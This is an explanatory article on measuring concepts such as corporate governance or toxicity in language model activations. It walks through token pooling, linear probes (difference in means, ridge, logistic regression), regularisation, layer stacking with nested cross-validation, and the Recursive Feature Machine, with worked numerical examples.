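# Linear probes and feature-learning methods for measuring concepts in language model activations

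## What does it mean to measure a concept in a model's activations?

A large language model predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can use to measure concepts such as toxicity or corporate governance. They collect texts that people have labelled as containing or not containing a concept, find a pattern in the activations that goes with the label, and apply that pattern to new texts. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) did this for hallucinations and for toxic, harmful and untruthful content. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) did it for environmental, social and governance (ESG) topics in financial text. Both papers compared two ways of finding the pattern. A linear probe fits a weighted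 sum of the activations to the labels. The Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) fits a more flexible, nonlinear predictor and then extracts the directions to which it is most sensitive.

The corpus of company reports and news articles behind the ESG study includes the sentence "each director has a statutory duty to disclose actual or potential conflicts of interest." We can ask whether this sentence concerns corporate governance, which is a yes-or-no question about presence. We can also ask how much it concerns governance, which is a question about degree, or concept strength. Perhaps it has more to do with governance than a remark about a firm's risk culture does, but less than a paragraph on who sits on the audit committee.

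Even the presence of a concept is hard to assess. Expert annotators labelled this sentence as not about governance, but its RFM score, computed from Google's Gemma-4-31B-it model, is among the five highest for sentences with that label. A reader may well disagree with the annotators. Degree is even harder to assess because the ESG dataset contains no human judgements of it.

### From a sentence to activations

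Both groups worked with decoder-only transformers, the design behind the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Such a model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding layer gives each token a vector, and a stack of blocks, usually called layers, then updates all the vectors again and again. Each block has a self-attention step, which mixes information from other tokens into a token's vector, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each vector by itself. Beaglehole and colleagues write the whole computation in three lines:

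$$A_1(X) = E(X), \qquad A_\ell(X) = B_\ell(A_{\ell-1}(X)) \ \text{ for } \ell = 2, \dots, L, \qquad f(X) = R(A_L(X))$$

Here $X$ is the tokenised text, $E$ is the embedding layer, $B_\ell$ is a block, and $R$ is the readout that converts the last layer's vectors into a prediction of the next token. Each $A_\ell(X)$ is a table with one row per token and $k$ columns, where $k$ is typically several thousand. Each row is an activation, the vector that one layer produces for one token.

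Suppose the sentence about directors comes to 16 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 blocks, so a single pass produces 512 activations, which contain well over a million numbers in total. These numbers are unlabeled. Hazenoot and colleagues note from earlier work that early blocks tend to capture low-level features of the text and later ones more abstract features, but no single column represents governance. The model stays frozen, meaning its weights don't change, and only the small predictor on top is trained.

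### From many activations to one

That predictor usually needs one vector per layer for each text, and the model has produced one per token. Researchers call the reduction token pooling, and there are three common versions. For a text of $T$ tokens with activations $h_1, \dots, h_T$ in some layer:

- Last-token pooling keeps $h_T$ and discards the rest.
- Mean pooling takes the average, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t$.
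- Max pooling goes through the columns one at a time and keeps the largest value in each.

If one column holds the values 0.1, 0.2, 3.0 and 0.1 over four tokens, last-token pooling gives 0.1, mean pooling gives 0.85 and max pooling gives 3.0. Mean pooling dilutes a signal that appears at only one token. Max pooling preserves that signal, but it also preserves outliers. Because the maxima of different columns can come from different tokens, the max-pooled vector may not match any activation the model produced.

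Researchers can justify keeping only the last token's vector because attention in these models is causal, meaning that a token's vector can draw on that token and earlier ones but not on later ones. For example, the vector for "director" can reflect the earlier word "each" but not the later word "duty". Only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. *Spectral Principal Paths* (2025) gives a simple derivation of how a concept could accumulate there. If every token's input vector carries some share of a concept's direction, the first attention step adds these shares into the last token's vector, weighting each share by how strongly the last token attends to the token it comes from. The derivation assumes that the concept is a direction in the input, so it illustrates a possible mechanism but does not prove that any particular concept ends up in the last token's vector.

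A model uses the last token's vector to predict the next word, and the information that helps predict the next word in a sentence about directors may have little to do with governance as a topic. Researchers therefore place the text inside a prompt template with fixed wording. In the ESG study, the template typically asks whether the text discusses the concept and ends in something like "Answer:". The last token then belongs to the template, and the model uses its vector to predict the answer to the question.

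The best pooling method depends on how it is used. Hazenoot and colleagues found that last-token pooling worked best for their probes on environmental sentences and max pooling worked best on social and governance ones. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that max pooling did worse than the last token in every case. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the ESG probes learned a new direction from the max-pooled vectors, whereas the other experiment fitted its direction to last-token activations, applied it to every token and kept the highest score. The second result shows that a direction learned at the last token does not carry over to other positions, but it does not show how well a direction learned across all tokens would do.

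Pooling the activations and pooling the scores are different operations, though they give the same result if pooling takes the mean and the score is a plain weighted sum. There are also more than three ways to pool. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark for pooling, defines 19, including averages over named entities only. One can also skip pooling and keep a score for every word, as *What are They Thinking?* (2026) does to track the concept of ambition through a text.

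### Concepts as directions

Why should a pattern for "governance" exist in these vectors, and why should it be a simple one? The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, put it informally as the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in some representation space. A concept vector is such a direction in the activation space of one layer, scaled to length one. Given a concept vector $c$ and an activation $h$, the natural score is the projection

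$$s = c \cdot h = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j h_j ,$$

which tells how far the activation extends in the concept's direction. The same vector can also serve for steering, where one adds it to the activations in order to push the model's output towards the concept.

Many authors read more into the hypothesis than the existence of a direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) takes it to imply that the projection rises or falls monotonically with the presence of the property, and *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes projection magnitude as reflecting concept strength. This is an additional claim, because a direction can separate all governance texts from all other texts even if a text's distance from the dividing line is unrelated to how much governance it contains.

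How well the linear representation hypothesis holds up depends on the version. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which all features that a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Counterexamples refute the strong form. Some models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. Many cases support the weak form, including sentiment, political perspective and the latitude of places, but it is nearly impossible to refute, since any failure can be counted as one of the features that aren't linear. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the strong claim is almost certainly false, but that directions approximate some concepts well and often scale monotonically over a useful range.

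The survey recommends making the claim specific by naming the model, the place in the model, the feature and the texts. One of its examples shows how much the definition of the feature matters. Researchers trained a small model on move sequences from the board game Othello and then fitted linear probes to its activations. Probes trained to classify the stone on a square as white or black reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes trained to classify it as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The activations did contain information about the board, but it was encoded by whose stone was on each square rather than by the stone's color.

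Governance is an awkward concept to measure because it has no opposite. Early formal work dealt with pairs such as male and female, where each pole defines the other. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to the many concepts that have no natural contrast. The negative class in a governance dataset is whatever other texts its makers choose, and the direction that a method finds will depend on that choice.

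A successful probe shows that information about a concept is linearly available in the activations, but Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) stress in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* that this does not establish that the model uses the information for its predictions. This gap is serious for explaining or steering the model, but it matters much less for measuring texts, because a probe's measurements can be useful whether or not the model uses the same information.

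### Why not simply ask the model?

The obvious alternative is to show the model the sentence and ask whether it is about governance. Hazenoot and colleagues did this as a baseline and computed a continuous score, $P(\text{Yes})/(P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No}))$, from the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No".

Measuring activations is useful because they can hold information that the model's answers leave out. Beaglehole and colleagues cite an exchange in which GPT-3.5 said it did not have the exact number of staff at the BBC, then gave the number when questioned indirectly. Both groups report that detectors trained on activations generally beat the same model's own answers. But in the ESG comparison, the probe learned from 1,000 labelled sentences, while the prompted model got a question and no examples. Some of the probe's lead may come from having learned how these particular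 annotators apply the label, which the sentence about directors suggests is not obvious, rather than from knowledge that the model failed to express.

Researchers measured concepts in text long before they could read activations, and the older methods remain the competition:

- A word list counts terms that belong to the concept. It is cheap and transparent, and it will take a "green" traffic light for an environmental topic.
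- An embedding model is a network built to turn a whole text into one vector. A simple classifier on top of that vector then predicts the label.
- A fine-tuned classifier is a language model whose own weights someone has adjusted on labelled examples of the concept. It tends to be accurate, and each new concept needs its own round of training.

### Judging the scores

Comparing these methods requires measures of success, and the choice of measure determines which of the two original questions the comparison answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are five paragraphs of ten sentences each, and a paragraph is labeled "yes" if it contains any sentence about governance.

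| Text | Governance sentences | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | yes | 0.6 |
| B | 5 | yes | 0.7 |
| C | 2 | yes | 0.9 |
| D | 0 | no | 0.3 |
| E | 0 | no | 0.1 |

**Accuracy** is the share of texts that a method classifies correctly, and it requires a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the method classifies all five texts correctly, so accuracy is 1. At 0.8, it flags only C and classifies only C, D and E correctly, so accuracy falls to 0.6.

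**F1** combines precision (P), the share of flagged texts that contain the concept, with recall (R), the share of concept-containing texts that the method flags: $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. At the threshold of 0.8, precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. F1 is especially useful when one class is rare. Of the 2,000 sentences in the governance dataset, 538 are labeled "yes", so a method that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 73% but finds none of the 538. The word-list baseline of Hazenoot and colleagues did little better on this dataset, with an accuracy of 0.741 and an F1 of 0.128.

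**AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. The table has six such pairs (A, B and C, each against D and E). The text with the concept scores higher in all six, so AUC is 1, the highest possible value.

**Spearman correlation** is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the scores and the ranks of the amounts of governance. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Among A, B and C the Spearman correlation is −1, because the paragraph with nine governance sentences scores lowest and the paragraph with two governance sentences scores highest. A score can therefore separate the classes perfectly and still order the texts within the positive class in reverse.

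Over all five texts, the Spearman correlation is about 0.56, because the three "yes" texts still rank above the two "no" texts. A method can therefore correlate fairly well with the amount of a concept just by detecting whether the concept is present. Training on yes-or-no labels does not prevent this, since A, B and C all have the same label and a method isn't penalized for ranking them in the wrong order.

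## How does a linear probe find and score a concept?

A linear probe scores an activation $h$ with a weighted sum of its $k$ columns:

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

where $w$ is a vector of $k$ weights and $b$ is a constant. Scaled to length one, $w$ is the probe's concept vector. Training a probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ from labelled texts. There are several ways to do this, and they can give quite different directions for the same texts.

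Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the features at each layer of image classifiers, without changing the networks. In one of these networks, ResNet-50, the error rate fell almost steadily from 0.99 for the probe on the raw input to 0.31 for the probe at the last block. The later layers rearranged the information so that a weighted sum could pick it up. They could not have added any, because no layer can contain more information about the image than the layer before it. A probe's accuracy therefore measures how easily a linear classifier can extract the label, and a low accuracy does not prove that the information is missing.

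### Three ways to choose the weights

We start with $n$ labelled texts and their pooled activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ from one layer. The label $y_i$ is $+1$ if text $i$ contains the concept and $-1$ if it does not.

The simplest method is the difference in means. It subtracts the average activation of the texts without the concept from the average activation of the texts with it:

$$w_{\text{DM}} = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

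Of all directions of length one, the difference-of-means direction puts the average scores of the two classes furthest apart. Its formula doesn't account for how widely the scores of individual texts vary around those averages.

Ridge regression treats the labels as numbers to predict and minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{w,b} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

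The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Squared error is a slightly odd target for a classifier, because a governance text that scores 3 adds $(1-3)^2 = 4$ to the error, as much as one that scores $-1$ and is misclassified. Ridge regression therefore pulls all governance texts towards the same score, whether they discuss governance throughout or mention it once.

Logistic regression models the probability that a text has the concept, $P(h) = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)})$, and minimises

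$$\min_{w,b} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot h_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. A governance text that scores 3 adds 0.05 to the loss, while one that scores $-3$ adds 3.05. The weights therefore depend mostly on texts near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Alain and Bengio used the multiclass version of this loss and pointed out that the problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

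Researchers currently use all three methods to extract concept vectors. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) uses the normalised weights of a linear or logistic regression as the concept vector and lists difference in means as an alternative. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) extracts directions at every block by difference in means, logistic regression and RFM, typically from 200 labelled prompts per task.

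### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that activations have only two columns. Texts without governance are centred on $(0,0)$ and texts with governance on $(1,1)$, so the concept raises both columns by the same amount. Within each class, the columns are independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 4 in the first column and 0.25 in the second. The first column may be much noisier because it also varies with the industry that a text is about.

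Difference in means gives the direction $(1,1)$, which weights the noisy column and the steady column equally. For normal distributions with a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the AUC of any direction $w$ has a simple formula:

$$\text{AUC}(w) = \Phi\left( \frac{w \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-)}{\sqrt{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}} \right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is how much higher a text with the concept scores, on average, than a text without it, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that difference. For $(1,1)$, the average difference is 2 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{8.5} \approx 2.92$, so the AUC is $\Phi(0.69)$, or about 0.75.

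The direction that maximises the AUC is the inverse covariance times the mean difference:

$$w^* = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-) = \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

This direction gives the steady column 16 times the weight of the noisy one. The average lead rises to 4.25, while its standard deviation happens to stay at 2.92. The AUC is about 0.93. The concept still moves the activations along $(1,1)$, but the best detector points about 41 degrees away from that line.

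Dividing each column by its standard deviation before taking the difference in means is a partial remedy that takes little compute, and it raises the AUC to about 0.92. This works because the noise in the example lies along individual columns, so it doesn't help when the noise lies along a direction that combines several columns.

### Weights and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem before people probed language models. They train linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a sensor can have a large weight without picking up the brain activity of interest, so a surgeon who used the weights to locate that activity might cut the wrong tissue.

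In the simplest example, the first channel records the signal plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are $(1,-1)$. The second channel contains no signal, and its weight is as large as the first's only because it cancels the disturbance.

The gap is larger in their second example, where the class means are $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$. Only the first channel's mean differs between the classes, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The optimal weights are proportional to $(1,2)$, so the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. This raises the correlation between score and label from 0.83 for the first channel alone to 0.92. Dividing each column by its standard deviation would not help, because the second channel's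 difference in means is zero on any scale.

Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter, since it extracts the signal, and distinguish it from the activation pattern, which tells how the signal shows up in the data. For a single linear classifier, one can compute the pattern from the filter by multiplying it by the covariance of the data:

$$a \propto \Sigma_h\, w$$

With the covariance within the classes, this gives $(4 \times 0.25,\ 0.25 \times 4) = (1,1)$ in the two-dimensional example, which is the mean difference again. The covariance of all the texts together gives the same direction. So difference in means estimates the pattern, and a well-trained regression estimates the filter.

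The same distinction applies to neural networks. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), the paper on PatternNet and PatternAttribution, notes that structured noise in the data largely determines the direction of a linear model's weight vector. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) tested this on simulated activations with a known concept direction. Rotating the noise turned the logistic-regression direction away from the concept direction, while a pattern-based direction stayed aligned with it. The paper also points out that the "noise" includes the signals of all other concepts. For a governance probe, the industry, tone and length of a text may all be noise.

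A probe direction that is optimal for the noise in one corpus may not be optimal in another. Suppose the two columns of the example swap variances in the new corpus, so that the second is now the noisy one. The concept still moves the activations along $(1,1)$, and difference in means keeps its AUC of 0.75, but the AUC of the formerly optimal direction $(0.25, 4)$ falls to about 0.65. Difference in means has its own weakness, since it picks up any other property that differs between the two classes of training texts.

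A direction can also steer a model towards a concept without being good at detecting it. Hsu and colleagues tested directions that two fine-tuning methods had learned for changing a model's output. The directions steered effectively but detected concepts only slightly better than random directions did.

### More dimensions than texts

The example assumed that we know the means and covariance exactly. In practice we estimate them, often from fewer texts than there are columns. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 columns per layer, and the training split of the ESG study has 1,000 sentences.

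Different weights can fit the training labels perfectly but score a new text differently, and the training data don't determine which score is right. For example, suppose there are two columns and two training texts, one at $(0,0)$ with label $-1$ and one at $(1,1)$ with label $+1$. With $b = -1$, the weights $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(1,1)$ all reproduce both labels, but they give a new text at $(1,0)$ scores of 1, $-1$ and 0, respectively.

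With 4,096 columns and 1,000 texts, infinitely many weight vectors normally fit the labels without error, even if the labels are random. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe's measurements mean nothing if it overfits because there are too many features. Logistic regression without a penalty has no solution in this situation. Once a direction separates the training texts perfectly, making the weights larger always reduces the loss, so they grow without limit.

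The penalty settles the choice. In the tiny case, a very small ridge penalty leads to $(1,1)$, the shortest of the weight vectors that fit. More generally, for yes-or-no labels the ridge direction is

$$w_{\text{ridge}} \propto \left(\Sigma + \frac{\alpha}{n} I\right)^{-1} (\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

where $\Sigma$ is now the covariance within the classes as estimated from the training texts, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty has the same effect as adding an equal amount of noise in every direction. When $\alpha$ is close to zero and there are plenty of texts, ridge regression gives the optimal direction from the example. When $\alpha$ is very large, the added noise swamps the real covariance and ridge regression gives the difference in means. Other values give something in between:

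| $\alpha/n$ | Direction | AUC in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 16) | 0.93 |
| 1 | (1, 4) | 0.89 |
| 10 | (1, 1.37) | 0.79 |
| very large | (1, 1) | 0.75 |

Regularisation only does harm in this table, because we know the true covariance. A covariance estimated from 1,000 texts with 4,096 columns is very poor. Within the two classes, the texts can vary in at most 998 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,098 others. Without a penalty, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, and any direction in which the two classes differ by accident but don't vary internally looks like a perfect detector. Adding $\alpha/n$ limits the weight such a direction can get.

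The choice of $\alpha$ therefore depends on how far we trust the estimated noise. Hazenoot and colleagues fixed it at 200 for every model and layer, after standardising each column to a variance of 1. With 1,000 training sentences, that adds 0.2 to the variance in every direction. In some cases, their probes worked well with few labels. With 100 labelled sentences, their probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an accuracy of 0.895 on environmental sentences, compared with 0.938 with 1,000. On governance, its accuracy with 100 was only 0.795, not far above the 0.73 that comes from always answering "no", and it rose to 0.876 with 1,000.

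One can also reduce the number of columns before training. *What are They Thinking?* did this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. This cut its probes from as many as 4,096 weights to fewer than 80 while keeping good accuracy. The purpose was to check that the information came from the activations and not from the capacity of the probe. The ambition probes were not short of data even before the reduction, since they had about 8,300 training texts.

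### Four scores from one probe

A trained probe's score can take several forms. One is the projection onto the concept vector, $c \cdot h$ with $c = w/\lVert w \rVert$. Another is the signed margin, $(w \cdot h + b)/\lVert w \rVert$, which is the distance from the decision boundary, positive on the side of the concept. In logistic regression, the unscaled value $w \cdot h + b$ is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no", and the logistic function converts it to a probability. Ridge regression also produces a score $w \cdot h + b$, but its training does not make that score a log-odds.

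The table shows how the optimal direction from the example scores three invented texts. If both classes are equally common, $b$ is $-2.125$. The last two columns contain other scores for comparison.

| Text | Activation | Projection | Signed margin | Log-odds | Probability | Cosine | Difference-in-means projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | (3, 0.4) | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 2.40 |
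| G | (1, 1) | 1.06 | 0.53 | 2.13 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 1.41 |
| H | (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

The projection, margin, log-odds and probability all rank the texts in the order G, F, H. We convert between these scores only by adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number or applying the logistic function, which all preserve order. AUC and Spearman correlation depend only on order, so they are the same for all four scores. Accuracy is also the same if we convert the threshold along with the scores.

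Cosine similarity can change the order of the texts because it divides each text's projection by the length of that text's own activation. H moves from last place to first because its activation is short and points almost exactly along the concept vector. Using a different direction can also change the order. For example, the difference-in-means direction puts F first because of the noisy column.

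Transformations that preserve the order of scores can still change the spacing between them. Log-odds of 5 and 10 correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.99995, which look nearly the same on a chart and would barely differ in an average. Hazenoot and colleagues scored paragraphs by log-odds when they tested whether scores rise with the amount of a concept. For display, they stretched their RFM scores, which are cosines, to run from −1 to 1. On that scale the sentence about directors' conflicts of interest gets 0.804, though the raw cosines are on the order of 0.01. Zero on the stretched scale is the midpoint of the observed range, so it does not mean that a text has no governance in it.

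A probability is also easy to misread. If a probe is well calibrated, about nine in ten texts with a score of 0.9 have the label "yes". The score does not mean that nine tenths of each text is about governance.

### Combining the layers

Everything so far concerns one layer, but a model has dozens. Researchers could pick the layer whose probe does best on validation texts, or average the scores from all layers. Hazenoot and colleagues used a third option called stacking, in which a second classifier learns from labelled texts how to weight the layers' scores.

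For Llama-3.1-8B they trained a ridge classifier on each of 31 layers, leaving out the earliest. Each text then has 31 scores, $s_1, \dots, s_{31}$, and a logistic regression combines them:

$$\text{log-odds} = \beta_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{31} \beta_\ell\, s_\ell$$

Each $s_\ell$ is a weighted sum of activations, so the result is also a weighted sum, over the pooled activations of all 31 layers (126,976 numbers). The second classifier learns only 31 weights and a constant.

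The second classifier needs training scores that resemble the ones it will get for new texts. With more columns than texts, a layer's probe can fit its own training texts very closely, even if the layer contains little about governance. If the second classifier learned from the probes' scores on those texts, it would give large weights to layers whose probes merely overfit.

Out-of-fold scoring gives each training text a score from a probe that was not trained on it. Researchers split the training texts into five parts, train a layer's probe on four of them, and use it to score the fifth. They repeat this until every part has been scored.

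To estimate accuracy, one also needs texts that played no part in training either stage. Hazenoot and colleagues therefore placed this procedure inside a second cross-validation, which makes it nested:

1. Set aside 400 of the 2,000 sentences as a test set and keep 1,600 for training.
2. Split the 1,600 into five parts of 320. For every layer, train a ridge classifier on 1,280 sentences and score the remaining 320, five times over.
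3. Train the logistic regression on the resulting table of 1,600 sentences by 31 scores.
4. Retrain each layer's ridge classifier on all 1,600 sentences and use it to score the 400 test sentences.
5. Combine these scores with the logistic regression from step 3 and compare the predictions with the labels.
6. Repeat with a different 400 sentences until every sentence has been in the test set once.

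For Llama-3.1-8B, this comes to 930 ridge classifiers and five logistic regressions. Even standardising the columns can leak information if held-out sentences are included in the mean and standard deviation, so Hazenoot and colleagues computed both separately in each fold, from the training sentences only.

Nested cross-validation prevents overly optimistic accuracy figures only for steps done inside it. During development, the researchers compared prompt templates for the probes by cross-validated accuracy on the same 2,000 sentences, and they acknowledge that this makes the reported figures somewhat optimistic.

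Hazenoot and colleagues advise against using the weights $\beta_\ell$ to find out which layers represent governance, because the layers' scores are highly correlated and the weights change a lot from fold to fold. Haufe and colleagues described the same problem for sensors. A layer can get a large weight because it cancels the noise in another layer, or a small weight despite having a good signal because its neighbours supply the same signal. To find out which layers represent the concept, one has to test each layer's probe on its own, as Alain and Bengio did.

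## How does the Recursive Feature Machine extract concept vectors?

The Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) starts with a predictor that can capture nonlinear patterns, whereas a linear probe can only use a weighted sum of an activation's entries. RFM then finds the directions in which a small change in the activation changes the prediction most, and uses them as the concept vectors.

### Where the method comes from

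RFM grew out of a proposal about how neural networks learn which properties of their input matter. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, $W$, and the product $W^\top W$ describes which input directions the layer amplifies and which it shrinks. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues proposed that training makes this product proportional to the average gradient outer product (AGOP), a matrix that records the directions to which the network's output is most sensitive. Their work appeared in *Science* in 2024.

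They tested the proposal on networks with five hidden layers, using 121 classification tasks. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. They also proved the claim for several simplified networks and training procedures, though not for fully connected networks in general.

An AGOP shows which features a network relies on, and these may differ from the concept the network was trained to recognise. In one experiment, they trained a network to recognise lipstick in photos of faces, and it reached 90.79% accuracy. The AGOP was largest at the pixels around the eyes. Accuracy fell by only 3.66% when they replaced the lips in every test photo with one person's lips, but by 27.22% when they did the same with the eyes. The AGOP had correctly identified what the network relied on, which was something that tends to accompany lipstick, perhaps eye makeup. Similarly, if the governance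 sentences in a training set are longer or more legalistic than the others, an AGOP may point to length or legal style.

Researchers can compute an AGOP for any predictor that has a gradient, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues added it to kernel machines, an older family of predictors that cannot learn on their own which features matter. They called the result a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM). On 121 tabular datasets, RFM averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel without feature learning.

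RFM's components are older than the method itself. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) traces the AGOP to statistical work from 1989, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues point to an earlier estimator that also alternated between fitting a function and estimating its gradient. The newest widely used implementation is xRFM, which Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues developed for tabular data (*xRFM*, 2025). Hazenoot and colleagues used it for the ESG study.

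### Kernel ridge regression

The predictor inside RFM scores a new text by comparing it with every training text. For training activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ from one layer, the score is

$$f(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma_i\, K(h, h_i)$$

where $K$ is the kernel, a function that measures how similar two activations are, and $\gamma_i$ is the weight of training text $i$. The simplest version of the Laplace kernel is

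$$K(h, h') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h - h' \rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

It equals 1 for identical activations and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity falls.

Fitting the predictor means choosing the $n$ weights, and there is an exact formula for them:

$$\gamma = (K + \alpha I)^{-1} y$$

Here $K$ is the table of similarities between all pairs of training texts, $y$ is the list of labels, and $\alpha$ is a ridge penalty like the one in the linear probe. With no penalty, the predictor reproduces every training label exactly. The method is called "kernel ridge regression" because it is equivalent to ridge regression on a transformed version of the activations, which can have infinitely many columns. The kernel gives the same result without computing those columns.

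Suppose there are only two training texts, one about governance with label 1 and one on another topic with label $-1$. They are at distance 1 from each other, the bandwidth is 1 and there is no penalty. Their similarity is $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, and the formula gives weights of 1.58 and $-1.58$. A new text at distance 0.5 from the governance text and distance 1 from the other gets

$$1.58 \times 0.61 - 1.58 \times 0.37 \approx 0.38$$

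A text that is far from both gets a score near 0, whichever side it is on. A linear probe's score instead keeps growing as the activation moves further in the direction of the concept. If a paragraph is far more focused on governance than any training text, a linear probe may score it very high while the kernel predictor's score falls back towards 0.

### Learning which differences matter

The ordinary distance between two activations weights all columns equally. Two governance sentences, one from a bank and one from a mining company, may be far apart because of their industries, and the kernel will then treat them as dissimilar. With thousands of columns, most of the distance may be unrelated to the concept.

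RFM therefore uses a distance with a learned matrix $M$:

$$\lVert h - h' \rVert_M = \sqrt{(h-h')^\top M\, (h-h')}$$

If $M$ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary distance, so the points $(0,0)$ and $(3,4)$ are 5 apart. If $M$ has 1 and 0 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, the distance ignores the second column and is 3. With 1 and 0.25 on the diagonal, it is about 3.6. Entries off the diagonal let $M$ stretch or shrink distances along combinations of columns. Multiplying each activation by the square root of $M$ and then using the ordinary distance gives the same result.

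### The loop

RFM alternates between fitting the predictor and updating the distance. The version that Beaglehole and colleagues apply to language models works as follows:

1. Set $M$ to the identity matrix.
2. Fit kernel ridge regression to the labels, using the Laplace kernel with the distance given by $M$.
3. At each training activation $h_i$, compute the gradient $\nabla f(h_i)$ of the fitted predictor with respect to its input.
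4. Multiply each gradient by itself to get a $k \times k$ table, and average the $n$ tables:

$$\text{AGOP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\, \nabla f(h_i)^\top$$

5. Use this matrix as the new $M$ and return to step 2.

The gradient is a list of $k$ slopes, one for each column of the activation. Each slope is the rate at which the small predictor's score would change if that column increased slightly and the others stayed the same. The researchers don't use the language model again after collecting its activations, so the AGOP does not measure how the language model itself uses the concept.

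For the Laplace kernel, the gradient is

$$\nabla f(h) = -\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{i} \gamma_i\, K_M(h,h_i)\, \frac{M(h-h_i)}{\lVert h-h_i\rVert_M}$$

When $M$ is the identity, each training text with a positive weight adds an arrow pointing from $h$ towards that text, and each text with a negative weight adds an arrow pointing away from it. Nearby texts have more influence than distant ones. (At a training activation, the sum skips that text's own term, because the kernel has a sharp peak there and no defined slope.)

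Every gradient is therefore built from differences between training activations. With 1,000 training sentences, these differences span at most 999 dimensions, and the gradients in later rounds stay within that space. A ridge probe's weights also lie in this space, so RFM has the same limit as a ridge probe when there are fewer texts than columns, and can only weight the available differences in another way.

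In step 4, the entry in row $j$ and column $l$ of the AGOP is the average product of the slopes for columns $j$ and $l$. Each diagonal entry is therefore the average squared slope of a single column. A column may raise the score for some texts and lower it for others, and squaring keeps those slopes from canceling out, as they could in a plain average of the gradients.

The first round is crude because its kernel weights all columns equally. Updating $M$ shrinks the directions that barely affected the first predictor's output, so the second predictor can compare texts mostly along the directions that mattered. Radhakrishnan and colleagues demonstrated the benefit with 553 photos of planes and trucks, each marked in the corner with a small star whose colour depended on the class. The predictor fit the training labels perfectly in every round, but test accuracy rose from 55.8% in the first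 round to 100% after $M$ had concentrated on the star. The example also confirms the lesson of the lipstick experiment, since the final predictor had learned to recognise the stars and could classify the photos without using the vehicles.

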